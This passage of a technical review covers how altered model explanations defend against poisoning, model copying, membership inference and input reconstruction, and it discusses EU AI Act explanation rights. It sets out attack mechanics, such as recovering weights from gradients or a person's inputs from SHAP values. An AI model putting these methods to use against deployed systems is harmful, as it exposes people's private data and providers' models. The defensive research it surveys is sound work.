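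### The legal duty to explain

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of a system in Annex III, a list of high-risk uses that includes employment and law enforcement. The right applies if a decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article's text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, entitles them to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

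An ordinary malware verdict on a file is unlikely to qualify. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide from the law firm Steptoe, lists safety components of critical digital infrastructure among the exceptions, so even a scanner that protects such infrastructure may fall outside the article. The duty matters for XRAND mainly if providers use the method in areas such as hiring.

A list that usually leaves out the most influential features would be a poor account of a decision's main elements, even though Article 86 doesn't require SHAP values or a complete list of features. Steptoe reads the article as requiring an explanation that people can use to exercise their rights. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, likewise argues that the explanation must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. Applicants can't challenge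 a decision effectively if the explanation leads them to contest the wrong reason.

The duty to explain a decision falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make it. An employer that buys a hiring model as a cloud service might receive only randomised explanations, and would then have to give applicants an account that it doesn't have.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main rules on Annex III systems, which are in Chapter III, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and keeps the earlier date.

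In practice, Article 86 probably binds few deployers yet. The same amending law exempts operators of high-risk systems that enter service before the Chapter III rules begin, unless the design changes significantly after that. Read literally, this covers every Annex III system now in use, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the same interpretation. Public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for the systems they use. The definition of a high-risk system has also been postponed, which makes Article 86 even harder to rely on before December 2027.

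EU data protection law already gives people a right to information about certain automated decisions. SmarterArticles' blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about a customer who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. According to the post, the court required a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied" that lets the person understand how their data were used, but not the algorithm itself or every step of the calculation. A short explanation can meet that standard, but one that deliberately replaces an influential feature with a weaker one would be much harder to defend.

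### Different explanations for different recipients

A provider could send randomised explanations to anonymous users and exact ones to people with a stronger claim to them. An applicant contesting a decision would get the true main reasons for their own case, and an auditor would get the exact aggregated ranking under a confidentiality agreement. EU law already gives some regulators a separate channel of this kind. Under the amended Article 77, authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which can request it from the provider or deployer. They might get exact attributions this way if the Act's documentation contains them.

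However, an attacker who obtains both the exact and the randomised explanation for the same file can see which features the provider has swapped. Since the swaps are permanent, a handful of such pairs could reveal most of them, and every randomised explanation the attacker has already collected would become more useful. The provider would have to limit who can get exact explanations and how many they can get.

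That is easier in hiring than in malware scanning, because an applicant usually receives only a few decisions and has to prove who they are. Anyone can produce thousands of files, so an attacker could keep submitting harmless programs until the scanner flagged some, then contest the verdicts. The scanner's operator could have staff review each complaint and state the main reason in words instead of releasing the full list of attributions. The operator could also publish only the first few reasons for each file, unaltered, but an attacker could then count which features appear most often.

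Whichever version users receive, the provider can tell them that it has randomised the order, and publish k, τ and ε. A defence that works only while attackers don't know about it offers little protection anyway. If analysts know that the first 60 places are unreliable, they can at least check a suspected cause before acting on it.

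## Altered explanations as a defence against theft of models and data

Even without poisoning the training data, an attacker can use explanations to copy a model, find out whether a particular record was used to train it, or reconstruct the private input behind someone else's explanation. Researchers have tried to stop each of these attacks by altering explanations before release, much as XRAND swaps top-ranked features to hinder poisoning.

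A poisoning attacker needs to know which features matter most across many files. Attackers who steal models or data need different information, so an altered explanation that stops one kind of attacker may not affect the others.

### Copying a model

To copy a model, an attacker needs to know how its output changes with its input. A gradient gives the slope of the output in every feature, whereas a label shows only which side of the decision boundary an input is on. For a linear model, f(x) = wᵀx + b, the gradient is w, so a single gradient explanation reveals every weight, and the output f(x) for the same input then gives b.

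Larger models take more queries to copy, but gradients still save many of them. Oksuz and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Milli and colleagues, in which a copy of a small network for handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned labels. SHAP and LIME values help less directly. An attacker can use them to decide which features to vary in the next query, or to train the copy to reproduce the target's explanations as well as its predictions.

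A defence has to make explanations less useful for training the copy. A small perturbation isn't enough, because an explanation can look different to a person and still contain most of the information needed for training. Yan and colleagues (2023) altered explanations with a simple method borrowed from attacks that fool image classifiers. According to Oksuz and colleagues, this changed the copy's accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and 0.65 points on CIFAR-10.

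The attacker also had the model's predictions. In a related attack from the same research group, adding explanations to predictions improved the copy by 1.25 to 9.25 points, depending on the dataset. If explanations contributed as little in the 2023 attack, even withholding them would have made the copy only slightly worse.

Ezzeddine and colleagues (2024) had more success with counterfactual explanations, which give an attacker examples just across the decision boundary. They built differential privacy into the counterfactual generator. Copied models then agreed with the target less often, at a rate closer to that of copies made without counterfactuals. The explanations remained partly useful.

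### Detecting a training record

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a patient's file, and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. If the training data came from a clinic for one disease, a positive answer reveals the patient's diagnosis.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that explanations computed by backpropagation can reveal whether a record was in the training data, because they contain information about the decision boundary near the input. When a model is confident, small changes to the input hardly affect its output, so the attributions within an explanation are small and vary little. Models are often more confident about records they were trained on. An attacker can therefore infer membership by setting a threshold on the variance of the attributions, or by training a classifier on whole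 explanations, which works slightly better.

Protecting only a model's predictions leaves the information in its explanations exposed. MemGuard, an earlier defence, adds noise to the model's confidence scores but doesn't change its explanations. Liu and colleagues (2024) tested MemGuard against an attack that alters the pixels an explanation ranks highest or lowest and records how the model's confidence falls. Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack still had an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885. The AUC is the probability that the attack gives a random training record a higher score than a random record from outside the training data, so guessing would give 0.5. A version of the attack without explanations also did well, so part of this success came from the repeated queries.

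### Training and explaining with differential privacy

Differential privacy can limit membership inference however the attacker goes about it. Here the guarantee compares two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record. If f and f′ are the models trained on them, then for every set S of possible models,

Pr[f ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f′ ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure. Now let h be any procedure that computes an explanation from the model alone. For any set E of explanations, let S be the set of models whose explanations fall in E. Then

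Pr[h(f) ∈ E] = Pr[f ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f′ ∈ S] + δ = e^ε · Pr[h(f′) ∈ E] + δ

The explanation has the same privacy guarantee as the model. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) applies this argument to the training data. An explanation can still reveal more to an attacker than a prediction does, but the total leakage stays within the limit already set for the model.

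By the same inequality, an attack that mislabels a share q of outside records as training records can correctly identify at most a share e^ε · q + δ of the training records. For q = 0.1% and negligible δ, the limit is 0.27% at ε = 1. At ε = 9 the formula gives more than 100%, so the guarantee does not limit the attack at that error rate.

Strong privacy guarantees can greatly reduce accuracy. When Patel and colleagues trained networks to classify film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy fell from 83.6% without privacy to 81% at ε = 10, 74% at ε = 2 and 52% at ε = 0.5. An explanation of the last model could be faithful and still be useless, because the model's accuracy is close to chance.

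The argument also fails if the explainer goes back to private data, as many do to see how the model behaves around an input. Patel and colleagues therefore designed an explainer that protects this reference data separately. For an input z, it looks for the linear explanation φ that minimises

L(φ) = (1/m) · Σ α(‖x − z‖) · (φᵀ(x − z) − f(x))², summed over the m reference records x

where α gives more weight to records near z. The explainer improves φ step by step by following the gradient of this loss, and adds random noise to the gradient each time. If α(d) is at most 1 / (2d(d + 1)) at every distance d, one record can change the gradient by no more than 1/m. With a large reference set, a little noise is therefore enough to hide any single record.

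Each new explanation uses up more of the privacy budget, so the explainer reuses old ones. If someone has already asked about a very similar input, it returns the stored explanation without using any more of the budget. Otherwise it starts from whichever past explanation fits best, and so usually needs fewer noisy steps. In tests with sequences of 1,500 queries, about the first 100 accounted for most of the budget used. Once the budget runs out, the explainer can still answer by combining explanations it has already released, though less accurately.

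With about 8.8 million film reviews as reference data and ε = 0.1 per query, the private explanations shared an average of 3.9 of their five most influential words with LIME's explanations and 2.6 with those of another non-private method. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from differences between explainers, not the noise.

XRAND, by contrast, moves nearly all of the model's top ten features even at a total budget of 10. Patel and colleagues can hide a single review and still report which words matter, because removing one review out of millions hardly changes them. XRAND has to hide which features matter, which is the information the user wants.

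Noise in the explainer does little to protect the training data if the model itself isn't private. Patel and colleagues prove a guarantee for this case, but its privacy budget grows in proportion to mε. For their m = 1.5 million census records and ε = 0.1, mε is about 150,000. They show that no general proof could give a much stronger guarantee, because a very unstable model might change all its predictions when a single training record is removed.

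### Clipping, masking and adding noise

DeepLeak, by Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, leaves the model alone and alters only the explanations. It applies three changes in order:

1. Clip every attribution to a fixed range, so that training records don't stand out through extreme values.
2. Set weak attributions to zero, because small but consistent differences can also reveal membership.
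3. Add random noise to what remains.

DeepLeak searches 20 combinations of settings for low leakage and high usefulness. It uses clipping, masking and noise for only five of the 15 explanation methods tested. For the other ten, including SHAP and LIME, it adjusts the method's existing settings. For SHAP on images, these settings are the number and shape of the patches, each given a single score. Fewer patches give a coarser explanation that leaks less.

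The researchers measured leakage as the share of training records that an attack identifies while mistaking 0.1% of outside records for training records. The attack sees only explanations. Some results are below, with differentially private training at ε of 8 to 10 for comparison. GTSRB is a collection of traffic-sign photographs.

| Explanation | Dataset | No defence | DeepLeak | Private training |
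|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | CIFAR-10 | 5.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| SHAP | CIFAR-100 | 11.80% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| SHAP | GTSRB | 28.83% | 0.29% | 8.23% |
| Saliency map | GTSRB | 5.84% | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Integrated Gradients | GTSRB | 43.52% | 15.88% | 0.39% |

Ben Hmida and colleagues report that DeepLeak reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%. It did better than private training on some explanations and much worse on others, but it didn't reduce the model's accuracy, which private training lowered by 2.5% to 10%. DeepLeak offers no formal guarantee.

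The usefulness figure is based on sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly, and lower sensitivity counts as more useful. It doesn't measure fidelity, and an explanation that gave every feature a score of zero for every input would be rated perfect. The researchers also considered a measure of infidelity but rejected it because its scale varied too much between methods.

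The 3.3% figure is the average rise across only the eight of 45 combinations of method and dataset in which sensitivity increased. The largest rise was 8.4%. In the rest, sensitivity stayed the same or fell, sometimes by more than 90%. For the methods with added noise, Ben Hmida and colleagues say sensitivity fell because the noise masks the effect of small changes to the input. That makes the explanation look more stable without making it more accurate.

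The leakage figures have weaknesses too. When the researchers trained their attack on members and non-members from the same distribution, it identified at most 0.52% of CIFAR-10 training records. The much higher figures came from training it with non-members from a different distribution, so the attack may partly be detecting unusual images rather than membership. The researchers also don't say whether they retrained the attack on the altered explanations, as a real attacker could.

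### Reconstructing a private input

An attacker may obtain an explanation that a service produced for someone else, for example through a leak, and use it to work out that person's data. Private training doesn't prevent this, because the person's record was submitted as a query and may never have been in the training data.

With SHAP, the attacker needs to know how each feature's value determines its attribution. For a linear model with independent features, the attacker can rearrange the earlier formula for SHAP values to get

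xj = E[xj] + φj / wj

Suppose a credit model uses age, the average age is 40, and its weight is 0.02. An attribution of 0.3 then means the applicant is 40 + 0.3/0.02 = 55 years old. The attacker can find the weight by submitting two applications of their own and dividing the difference in attributions by the difference in age. Either application then gives the average age. Oksuz and colleagues cite a proof by Toma and Kikuchi (2024) that exact SHAP values let an attacker reconstruct the inputs of a linear regression without error. For more complicated models, the attacker trains a network on their own queries to estimate inputs from attributions.

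For images, the attacker needs spatial detail, because a heat map often preserves the outline of a face along with things like glasses or a hat. GNIME, by Jeong, Lee and colleagues, in *Learning to Generate Inversion-Resistant Model Explanations* (2022), tries to remove this detail by training two networks against each other. One reconstructs the image x from the explanation e and the prediction ŷ. The other produces an altered explanation ê. In each round of training, the reconstruction network first minimises

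R(x, from e) + R(x, from ê)

where R is the mean squared error between the original and the reconstructed image. The noise network then minimises

‖ê − e‖² − λ · R(x, from ê)

with the first term averaged over the pixels. That term keeps the altered explanation close to the original, and the second rewards the network for spoiling the reconstruction. λ sets the balance between them, and was 500 for faces. After training, the provider discards the reconstruction network and passes every explanation through the noise network before releasing it. The noise depends only on the explanation and the prediction, so asking again about the same image gives the same result and the attacker has nothing to average out.

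Jeong and colleagues tested GNIME on a model that recognises 1,000 people. For each defence, they trained a new reconstruction network on the altered explanations, as an attacker with access to the service would. The table gives the share of reconstructed faces that a separate classifier matched to the right person. The random noise and the optimised noise were each about as large as GNIME's.

| Explanation | No defence | Random noise | Optimised noise | GNIME |
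|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10.0% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 11.0% | 8.6% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| LRP | 21.5% | 15.6% | 12.1% | 3.3% |

An attacker who had only the predictions succeeded 2.2% of the time, so GNIME removed most of the advantage the explanations gave. The optimised noise did worse because it targeted one reconstruction network and was less effective against a newly trained one.

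In a second test, the attacker had to train on photographs from a different collection of faces. GNIME cut the success rate with LRP from 20.9% to 0.12%, which Jeong and colleagues present as a sign that it works even better against a realistic attacker. But this attacker could ignore the altered explanations and succeed 1.7% of the time using only predictions, so in effect GNIME cut the success rate to about 1.7%.

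To check fidelity, they multiplied each image, pixel by pixel, by its original explanation and by its altered one, then compared the model's internal representations of the two results. A score of 1 means no difference. Scores ranged from 0.67 for LRP on faces to 0.96 for gradients on handwritten digits. LRP on faces therefore had both the greatest need for protection and the greatest loss of fidelity. A provider can improve fidelity by reducing the noise, but this also reduces protection. In one test, reducing the noise variance to an eighth raised the score from 0.63 to 0.85. The score doesn't show how many of the most important pixels stay the same.

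GNIME doesn't protect against attackers who compute explanations on a surrogate model. Jeong and colleagues argue that this calls for a defence against model copying, and they tested one that distorts the prediction scores. With this defence, the reconstructed faces were about as poor as those obtained under GNIME with LRP.

Sometimes an attacker wants to learn only one sensitive attribute, such as race or sex. Removing it from the model's inputs doesn't necessarily help, because attributions for related features can reveal it. Allana and Dara (2025) add noise to feature explanations to prevent this. Oksuz and colleagues single out Allana and Dara's evaluation because it measures the attack's success, the faithfulness of the explanations and the model's usefulness together. The noise doesn't affect explanations that the attacker derives independently.

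### Changing the model or the form of the explanation

A provider can also change the system being explained. Moving-target defences do this regularly so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Sánchez Collado evaluated a lightweight version for intrusion detection in power grids. It spreads importance over different features and removes fragile correlations that the detector had relied on. He reports that this made the detector significantly more robust with little overhead.

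In principle, this approach has an advantage over XRAND because the provider can release exact explanations of the changed model, so users aren't misled. Changing the model also makes surrogates of the old one less useful, which XRAND does not do. However, the defence protects the detector's decisions, not the privacy of its data.

In *Models that are interpretable but not transparent* (2025), Zhong, Chen and Rudin propose another defence, Faithful Defense, which gives logical rules as explanations. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the rules remain faithful to the model but reveal less about its decision boundary.

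An invented example shows how both can be possible. A lender's model rejects anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income or who has missed more than two payments. The lender could truthfully give either reason to an applicant who meets both conditions. If it has already told other applicants about the debt limit, repeating it reveals nothing new about the model. The explanation is incomplete but true, which matters if the applicant wants to contest the decision. This would not stop poisoning, though, because even one true rule reveals a feature worth tampering with.

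### Comparison with top-k swapping

A dash in the table means that the answer is unclear.

| Defence | What it protects | What it changes | Guarantee | Fidelity cost | Adaptive attacker tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAND's top-k swapping | Feature ranking, against poisoning | Order of the top k + τ features | Differential privacy claimed, but the proof has gaps | About 0.5 of the top ten keep their places at ε = 10 | No |
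| Small perturbation | Model, against copying | Attributions | None | – | No |
| Private counterfactuals | Model, against copying | Counterfactuals | Differential privacy | Some loss of usefulness | – |
| MemGuard | Membership of training data | Prediction scores | None for explanations | None | Yes, and an attack using explanations succeeded |
| Private training | Training records | Model | Differential privacy | Explanations describe a less accurate model | The guarantee covers any attacker |
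| Private local explanations | Reference data | Fitting of the explanation | Differential privacy | 3.9 of the top five words shared with LIME at ε = 0.1 | The guarantee covers any attacker |
| DeepLeak | Membership of training data | Attributions or explainer settings | None | Not measured | Not stated |
| GNIME | Private input images | Attributions | None | Similarity of 0.67 to 0.96 | Yes, retrained on altered explanations |
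| Noise on feature explanations | Sensitive attributes of inputs | Attributions | – | Measured together with the attack's success | – |
| Moving-target defence | Intrusion detector's decisions | Features the model relies on | – | None in principle | – |
| Faithful Defense | Model, against copying | Choice of rules | – | Rules are true but incomplete | – |

Nobody has tested XRAND against copying, membership inference or reconstruction, and there are reasons to expect it to offer little protection. With k = 10 and τ = 50, it leaves the attributions of about 2,290 of EMBER's 2,351 features exact, so an attacker could still use those to reconstruct a file's values. Fully swapping two attributions doesn't change an explanation's variance. XRAND often makes the two values equal instead, which lowers the variance slightly, but this may not be enough to hide a training record.

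The defences against theft probably wouldn't stop poisoning either. DeepLeak's random noise averages out when an attacker adds up explanations of many files. GNIME and the private explanations of Patel and colleagues are designed to preserve the important features, which a poisoning attacker is looking for.

A provider facing several of these threats would need more than one defence and would have to test them together. Oksuz and colleagues recommend testing everything a service releases in combination, since attackers can use whichever output is least protected. For example, if a scanner randomised its SHAP values but returned exact counterfactuals, an attacker could count which features the counterfactuals change most often and choose a trigger from those.
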